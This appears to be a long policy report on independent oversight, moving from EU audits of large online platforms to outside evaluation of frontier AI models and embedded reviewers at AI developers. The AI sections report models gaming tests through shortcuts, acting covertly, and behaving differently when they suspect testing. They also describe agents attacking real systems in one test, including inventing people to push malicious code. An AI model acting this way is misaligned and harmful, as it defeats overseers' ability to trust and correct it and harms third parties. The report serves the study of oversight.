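For YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the options. KPMG set a harder test for TikTok and could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its ranking systems during the year. TikTok's weaker result therefore does not mean that its control worked less well than YouTube's.

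None of the three tests measured how much the feed changed. A control that replaces two videos in a hundred could pass the YouTube test as easily as one that replaces eighty. An auditor could instead set a minimum change in advance, change the setting on a sample of accounts and recheck their feeds over several weeks.

The choice of test also matters for Article 38, which requires at least one ranking option that does not use profiling. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option switched on. EY did not mention the problem. It had copied its test from the wording of the law, which does not cover how long the choice must last.

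### What three rounds of reports found

In the 2024 round, EY audited about half of the 19 services, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. Only Wikipedia received a clean report, which covered all 77 of its duties. Booking.com met 33 of its 80 duties and failed 17, and Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on the other 30.

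In the audits, seven of the 19 services did not get a clean result on their basic transparency reports, according to Zornetta. The most common problems were in the figures on companies' use of automated tools and on content moderation they started themselves.

KPMG (2026) compared the conclusions on individual duties in the first two rounds:

| Conclusion | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
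| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, one of the auditors, calls this a steady improvement. But six newly designated services had joined the audit programme, and researchers count the conclusions in different ways. If duties without a verdict are left out, Zornetta's figures for 2024 are about 89% compliant, 8% partly compliant and 3% non-compliant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in which services and duties were counted.

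The overall opinions look much worse. In the 2025 round, KPMG counted 19 negative opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and only one fully positive (Stripchat, a pornography site). Wikipedia did not repeat its clean result. The 19 negative opinions are consistent with the 6% because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. If a company had 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others, it would have about a 2% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a company with one minor fault from one with serious failings.

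A positive audit opinion does not reliably show that a service is safe either. In March 2026 the European Commission accused Stripchat, Pornhub and two other pornography sites of failing to assess the risks to children with objective and thorough methods, as reported in The Star's *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines* (2026). One of the four was the only service to receive a fully positive audit in the 2025 round. If the Commission confirms its preliminary charges, that service will have failed one of the DSA's central duties.

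FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the site again refused to introduce age verification across its service, and that FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk.

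FTI also disagreed with AliExpress in the 2026 round. The marketplace rated the risk of fraud on its service as "very low", but FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough. The Commission had already fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of such goods. In both cases, the auditor considered whether the company's measures existed and whether they worked.

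### Why auditors skip areas under investigation

Many auditors in the 2026 round gave no conclusion on matters that regulators were investigating. KPMG did not judge TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because authorities in Brussels or Dublin were examining them. Deloitte left seven areas of risk out of its audit of the online retailer Shein, some of them related to how the company explains its ranking systems and lets users change them. Deloitte said that the Commission's proceedings were confidential and that it could not obtain all the relevant information.

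Auditors began leaving out provisions in the 2024 round, when EY omitted 14 at Facebook and KPMG omitted six at TikTok. EY reasoned that it could not be confident enough to give a conclusion because the Commission might hold significant evidence that contradicted EY's own. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes this as a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through their industry group, the European Contact Group.

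FTI's audit of X gives some support to the auditors' caution, because it shows that an auditor can miss what a regulator finds, even with access to the company. FTI did assess the areas under investigation, and found that X had not shown that its risk assessments were robust. But after reviewing X's internal processes, it also concluded that the company gave researchers proper access to public data. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary finding, and it later fined X €40 million for failing in this duty.

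Holznagel argues that the law does not allow auditors to skip matters under investigation. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it was unable to examine something, but it does not exempt these matters, and EY itself reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Confidentiality can justify removing details from the public version of a report, but not skipping the audit work. Holznagel also thinks that an open investigation should count as a reason for doubt, which under the audit regulation calls for more tests.

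Auditors can justify withholding a formal conclusion during an investigation, since the Commission may know more than they do, but skipping the tests is harder to justify. An auditor could publish what it examined and found, with a warning about the investigation. It would need the company's records, which it has a right to see, but not the Commission's file.

The omissions affect the duties that outsiders most need audited. In 2024, the audits of both Facebook and TikTok left out the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect minors and to give researchers public data. KPMG left out TikTok's protection of minors again in 2026, so a parent cannot learn from either audit whether TikTok's measures protect a 14-year-old from self-harm videos. The omissions can also make a company's results look better, because a duty that would have received a negative conclusion is no longer counted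 once an investigation opens.

### Reports that are hard to compare

The yearly reports were partly meant to let outsiders see whether a company was improving, but the companies' risk assessments, which auditors examine, have become harder to compare. In 2026 Meta combined its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one document with 45% fewer pages, and changed how it ranks systemic risks. Scott and Jahangir report that XVideos, TikTok, Bing, Pornhub and Shein also changed their scoring.

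If a company rates the risk from self-harm content 4 out of 5 one year and "medium" on a three-level scale the next, readers can't tell whether the risk fell or only the scale changed, unless the company also rates the new year's risk on the old scale. A shorter report is weaker evidence of a problem than a changed scale, because a combined report can leave out repeated text. According to Solarova and colleagues, EY's 2024 audits of Facebook and Instagram were already nearly identical in method and conclusions.

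The scope of the audits has also changed. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the 2025 reports of five platforms covered their promises under a code on hate speech, and that a code on disinformation enters the audits for 2025–2026. Companies also use different audit periods, which makes platforms difficult to compare even within the same round.

### Who pays the auditor and sets the standard

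Critics object that a company chooses and pays the firm that judges it. The limits on fees and other services reduce this conflict of interest, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. Zornetta adds that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms. After FTI's critical 2024 audit, X hired a different firm for the next round, while most companies kept theirs. X may have had other reasons for the change, but other audit firms could see that FTI was not rehired after a critical report.

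The auditors can reply that the same arrangement is normal for company accounts, that the law forbids interference and that regulators receive the full reports. They can also point to the many negative opinions. FTI's findings on Pornhub and AliExpress show that a paid auditor can contradict its client on matters that could lead to large fines. Solarova and colleagues mention alternatives such as regular changes of audit firm or publicly funded auditors, but neither would make up for weak tests.

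The companies also supply the benchmarks. Holznagel found that EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, and that EY never explained in its Facebook report why one of Meta's definitions was insufficient. Some of those definitions were generous:

- Facebook treated 72 hours as "without undue delay" for handling complaints.
- It began temporary blocks for users who "frequently" posted illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the first block lasted 24 hours.
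- It met the duty not to show profiled advertising to users it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors by relying on the age that users declare.

By the last of these benchmarks, Facebook could comply while showing profiled advertising to a 14-year-old who had claimed to be 18.

The regulation's wording partly supports the audit firms, since it says that tests should be based on the company's benchmarks. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the final version dropped any suggestion that auditors should replace the company's criteria with their own, although auditors may comment on a benchmark in a "positive with comments" conclusion. Holznagel counters that the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, which they cannot do without interpreting it.

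Holznagel's reading fits the regulation as a whole better. Under the regulation, auditors are to work out, for example, what counts as an appropriate measure to protect minors on the service they are auditing, and to design their methods without influence from the company. FTI did make its own judgement about age verification at Pornhub, and it used readability tests to check whether X's terms were clear. The companies' benchmarks still have some value, because outsiders did not know about Facebook's 72-hour limit before the audit.

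When auditors interpret a duty differently, the same conclusion can mean different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the audits of eight platforms on the duty to let users disclose paid content, such as influencer advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour, but found all eight platforms compliant.

### Checking procedures instead of harm

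Auditors often checked whether a company had followed a procedure but rarely measured the effects on users. For YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for each score, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had assessed the risks itself. EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, explaining that algorithms may behave inconsistently or contain biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers. This explanation is hard to accept, because inconsistency and bias are reasons to test a ranking system.

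The auditors have a better defence on the risk assessments. Article 34 requires a company to assess its risks, so checking how it did so is part of the job, and no regulator has said what level of exposure to harmful videos is acceptable. But Article 35 requires the company's measures to be effective, and the audit regulation tells auditors to compare how a company dealt with the risks before and after it introduced a measure. To test whether a ranking change was effective, an auditor with TikTok's logs could calculate the share of self-harm videos in teenagers' feeds before and after it, rather than only checking whether a committee approved it.

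Zornetta also found that few auditors systematically compared a platform's yearly figures on content moderation with the records it sends to the Commission's public database. A mismatch would show that the figures or the records were wrong, or that they covered different things.

### Proposals to test ranking systems within the audits

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users to the audits. They sketch a study of the ban on profiled advertising to minors, in which an auditor would create accounts with declared ages of 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 and give both groups the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries. The accounts would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would count how many advertisements matched each account's interests.

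The researchers have not run this study. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors if the minors' accounts did not see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts. But a small study could miss a real difference, and an advertisement for a game may appear because it is popular, without any profiling. A better comparison would include minors' accounts with no interests to show how often advertisements match by chance.

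The method suits auditors better than academics in one respect, because auditors could check results from the test accounts against the company's logs and ask engineers why an advertisement appeared. The audit regulation already mentions tests in simulated environments and on live systems, including scraping and attempts to defeat safeguards, but requires tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. Test accounts would still cover only part of the DSA, since they cannot be used to check staffing or internal complaint records. Scripted users also do not behave like real teenagers.

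*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision tree for judging risks to fundamental rights, a task that lacks a shared method. The assessor works through the parts of a platform, the people affected, the right at stake, and how severe and reversible the harm would be. The assessor must set explicit thresholds, so that a reader can trace a conclusion back to the judgements behind it. The researchers developed the tree in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented users, but have not tested whether two auditors using it on the same platform would reach the same conclusion.

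The Commission could require stronger tests before it accepts an audit. Holznagel suggests that it could treat a poor audit as a breach of Article 37 by the platform, challenge an auditor's qualifications, support voluntary standards or revise the audit regulation. A revision could require tests of every ranking system and stop auditors from skipping matters under investigation. It would also have to define how much a feed must change to give the user real control, which the companies and their auditors now decide among themselves.

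## Frontier AI models tested by outsiders

Outside evaluators of frontier models mostly depend on the developer's consent, whereas auditors of very large platforms have a legal right of access to the company. Before a release, the developer decides who may test the model, which version they get and how long they have. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular tests models' hacking skills. Governments also run tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

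### What the developer supplies and who may publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work by outsiders. In an independent evaluation, they run their own tests on an early version of the model. In a methodology review, they check the company's tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and rate how helpful it is.

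OpenAI used a methodology review for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It had trained the models further to find out how dangerous a criminal could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that training, so reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and publicly explained why it rejected some recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that such reviews cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

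OpenAI gives independent evaluators early versions of a model and some of its own results. When the question requires it, they also get a version with fewer safeguards or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). METR and Apollo Research have had access to the chain of thought since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

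The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers' arrangements for outside testing in late 2025, partly from their survey answers. The week reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Who wrote or published the findings |
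|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | AISI and Apollo Research | About a week | An early version | Evaluators, after company review |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine, including METR and AISI | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators, after company review |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Filters switched off | Google DeepMind's own staff |
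| Grok 4 (xAI) | Unnamed | More than five weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators, after company review |

The institute found no mention of outside tests for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The longest access period is also not typical, since a company may give one evaluator five weeks and another five days. OpenAI had already rolled out GPT-5 widely among its own staff when the outside tests ended, so the tests could inform the public release but not the internal rollout.

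Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs and anything an evaluator discovers by using it are confidential, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. Once the model is public, evaluators can test the released version and publish without approval, but OpenAI does not release the version without safety training. As the excerpts are worded, an evaluator who used that version to show that a model could help make a pathogen would still need approval after the launch. The evaluator might also be unable to repeat the test on the public model, because its filters block the questions.

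METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI's review, so the clause does not generally prevent publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has blocked other reports, just as nobody could count the hiring audits that New York employers paid for but did not publish. OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator regardless of the result, and some decline. Even unpaid evaluators have a reason not to displease the company, because they need access to its next model.

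In September 2026 OpenAI set out looser terms for future work. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A right to request redactions is weaker than a right to approve the whole text. OpenAI also wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages a model's risks adequately, and to check whether staff followed the conditions in them. The assessments could last weeks or months, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

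### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an evaluator runs a model *n* times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails once in 110 attempts would still complete 300 runs without a failure about 6% of the time. If people gave that model a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 9,000 of them. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000 runs without a failure.

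Someone also has to check whether the model passed its tests legitimately. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test. Tests can also underestimate a model. In AISI's simulated networks, raising the amount of text an AI agent could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI notes that such a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

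The rule of 3 ÷ *n* also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a developer's supplier had hidden a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it reads a certain phrase, the model could pass any number of tests that leave out the phrase. Evaluators can prove with prompts alone that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to prove that it can't or never will.

### Three levels of access

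Casper and colleagues made the early case for deeper access in 2024. They argued, among other things, that testers who see only a model's outputs may attribute a behaviour to the wrong cause and cannot reliably find backdoors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) develops this argument into a taxonomy of three levels that combine access to the model with information about it.

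| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, possibly with filters off | Basic facts, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | That the model has some dangerous abilities, or that a simple attack works |
| AL2 | Also the probability of each output token, some internal activations, and further training on the evaluator's data | Also the company's test methods and the performance of its filters | How likely a rare answer is, and what the model can do once training has removed its refusals |
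| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, and the filters on their own | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims, with the best chance of finding hidden behaviour |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Gradients show how small changes to the model or its input would change the answer, so an evaluator can use them to search for an input that defeats a safeguard instead of guessing.

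The gain from AL1 to AL2 is easiest to see with a rare answer. If a model answers "yes" to a question once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". With token probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.1% from one query. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in countless ways and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

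Further training helps an evaluator tell whether a model is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge to do so. The evaluator trains the model to answer harmless questions in a field where it used to refuse, then asks a dangerous one. If the model answers correctly, it already had the knowledge, provided that the training examples did not contain it.

The taxonomy suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for step changes or where the release decision depends on the result. However, the labels are not yet used consistently. A version without safety filters qualifies as grey-box access under the broader definition, but the taxonomy counts it as black-box because the evaluator still sees only outputs. The taxonomy also counts the raw chain of thought as black-box, while Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same three levels, put it in AL2. A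 company that reports "AL1 access" therefore tells readers little unless it also lists what the evaluator received.

Deep access is of limited use if evaluators have little time. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new methods, build their own testing software or rerun failed tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, four times as long as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

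### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Recent models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. Suppose a model never fails in 300 runs but suspects a test in 270 of them. Only the other 30 runs show how it behaves when it takes the task to be real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is about 10% instead of 1%. The evaluator cannot make this correction without knowing which 30 runs those were, and more runs of the same kind would help very little.

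Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5 show how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a result hard to interpret. The researchers led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. A model that wanted to avoid this would have answered badly on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in both variants of the test. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in samples without the threat. An evaluator without access to the chain of thought would have seen only the perfect scores. The model may have had no wish to hide its abilities, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

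Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outsiders now need to see and change what happens inside a model. Its most direct evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information:

| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
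|---|---|---|
| Removed thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Added thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Both changes point the same way, so the suspicion of being tested affected the behaviour. Even with the added thoughts, o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke covert actions, so the figures don't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

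Reading a model's chain of thought is not enough if the model can suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic found such suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview's activations in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Another Anthropic technique, which translates activations into sentences, found signs of it 16% of the time where the model had written nothing about it. These techniques can be wrong too, and their results differ enough that there is no settled measure. But an evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have missed most of the cases that either technique found.

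Anthropic has also suppressed the activations linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misbehaviour then became more common. Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get the same tools as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that an alternative works equally well. Apollo's business is testing for deception, so it would gain from such a rule, but its argument holds here because the figures for Mythos Preview are Anthropic's own and outsiders cannot check them without access to activations.

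### The case for limiting access, constraint by constraint

Hurel and colleagues work at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. From three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, they built a matrix that sets types of access against types of security risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

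| What the evaluator receives | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | None rated | High | Low |
| Right to read internals | High | None rated | Medium | High |
| Right to change internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | None rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Past test results | None rated | Low | Medium | High |

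The researchers conclude that every type of access carries some risk, and that the right to change a model's internals carries the most. They call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which decides what access outsiders get to its own models, paid for the project. The matrix is most useful for matching safeguards to risks, and gives little idea of how often the threats occur.

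Theft of the weights would be the worst loss, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. The closest precedent in the RUSI paper is LLaMA. Meta gave copies to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and someone then put the whole model, weights included, on a file-sharing network. Evaluators can run many grey-box and some white-box tests without a copy, either through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers or by working on the developer's premises. Some risk remains, since researchers have recovered parts of a commercial model from its answers and token probabilities. But these arrangements make the risk of theft a reason to control outsiders' access to the internals, and a much weaker reason to refuse it altogether.

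Test records can also contain dangerous information. A full transcript of a biology test might include usable details about a pathogen, and a report on a safeguard's weak spot could help an attacker. This is a good reason to delay or redact such details, but it does not justify letting a company control the conclusion, because readers can learn whether a model passed or failed without seeing the dangerous details.

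Companies can stretch the trade secrets objection more easily. An evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and companies worry that evaluators' staff working on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The contract excerpts from OpenAI contain no equivalent of the European rule that regulators receive a platform's unredacted audit report, so nobody independent can check whether information was withheld because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing.

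External testing takes up developers' staff time, because they have to set up secure access and answer questions. They sometimes have to postpone a release, and the model may change so much during a long test that the results no longer apply to the released version. Few outside organisations can do this work. Evaluators could reduce the burden by repeating only the company's most surprising or borderline tests, as the Frontier Model Forum says they commonly do. OpenAI's review of gpt-oss took several weeks, and the company now expects other assessments to take as long or longer. A one-week limit therefore seems to reflect release schedules more than what a developer can manage.

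### Tests that reached real people and systems

The constraint with the clearest recent evidence is the safety of the tests themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attacked simulated computer networks in 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do, and left internet access on so that they could download tools. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

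In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

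The testers' choices and mistakes contributed to this behavior. They had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and errors in some task descriptions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the activity was caught by general security monitoring. Yet some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

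The incident also shows how little can be concluded from a small number of runs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The five models that never did had 44 runs between them, so by the 3 ÷ *n* rule their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the rate for any one model could be much higher. These figures are themselves uncertain because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others, and later agents found and used them.

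Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. The made-up target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Evaluators usually worry that a model will distinguish tests from real tasks, but here a model's apparent failure to do so had a worse result.

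OpenAI (2026) disclosed both cases on 4 August. It promised to review how it identifies risky outside evaluations, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop. The announcement contained no finished rules for outside testers. The stricter isolation that OpenAI began to introduce that summer covers its own research systems. AISI was more specific about its own tests. It will require a justification for internet access, monitor runs as they happen and check that each task has a permitted solution.

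Neither incident involved weights or activations, so limits on deeper access would not have prevented them. The RUSI matrix, published two months earlier, would not have flagged them either, because it focuses on attackers and human mistakes and excludes models that misbehave on their own. Tighter controls can weaken the evidence, since an agent tested without internet access may perform worse than it would in a criminal's hands. AISI is therefore building controls that restrict where an agent can connect without cutting it off completely.

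### Testers without a contract

Anyone else who wants to test a frontier model uses an ordinary account and usually has to accept terms that forbid bypassing the safeguards. A researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions in 300 different ways looks much like someone who wants to build a bomb. The company may end the study by closing the account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit for publishing the results.

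In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. The technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Hurel and colleagues cite the proposal's finding that companies' policies vary widely and that some give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

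Companies can object that an attacker would also claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or companies could offer a proper appeal after a ban. But vouching favours people with an institution behind them, and an appeal comes only after the work has been interrupted. Qualified researchers whom X blocks from scraping can rely on the DSA, while model testers under the proposal would depend on the company keeping its promise.

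OpenAI has since added two narrower ways for outsiders to test its models. In *Early access for safety testing*, it invited safety researchers to apply to test models before release, which leaves the choice of researchers to the company. It also pays outsiders who report certain kinds of misuse, such as hidden instructions that trick its agents into leaking data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, testers must target only their own accounts, and the behaviour must occur at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easy to confirm, but it excludes a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, however many people use the product.

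The RUSI paper recommends, among other safeguards, that contracts between developers and evaluators include liability waivers and safe-harbour clauses for good-faith research. These clauses would protect evaluators such as METR or Irregular, but not a graduate student with a paid subscription, whose only contract is the terms of service.

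## Reviewers working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testers who get a model for a week or two before its release see little of how the company trains, monitors and uses it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, though no law required it, to admit embedded reviewers, who work inside the company but are employed by an outside evaluator. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access as a first step towards slowing AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic gave its reviewers access similar to an employee's, while OpenAI set narrower terms. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

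### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of the nonprofit METR received company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

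Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to the six METR evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, if a question justifies it. The six also work separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

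The publication terms are the most generous part. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not reveal what was redacted. The two sides negotiated over these terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the agency had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

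METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

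### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
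- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.
- Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

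Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in some detail. Apollo's appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
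| Access | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Own assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

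METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies, though the companies supply computing power. The two OpenAI agreements in the table expire automatically. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is also voluntary, so Anthropic could decline to renew it, much as Meta chose not to repeat its 2020 election study.

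Altman had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer would have to reveal those worries to OpenAI first.

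Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But inside sources matter most for facts that no document records, and OpenAI decides whether to confirm those.

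Transluce has access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. If that model deceived its testers and the released models did not, the public would see only the results for the released models, while OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to that committee, and will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

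OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI had an example to follow, though some of the limits may be those of a first attempt. OpenAI's agreement with METR is also narrower than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

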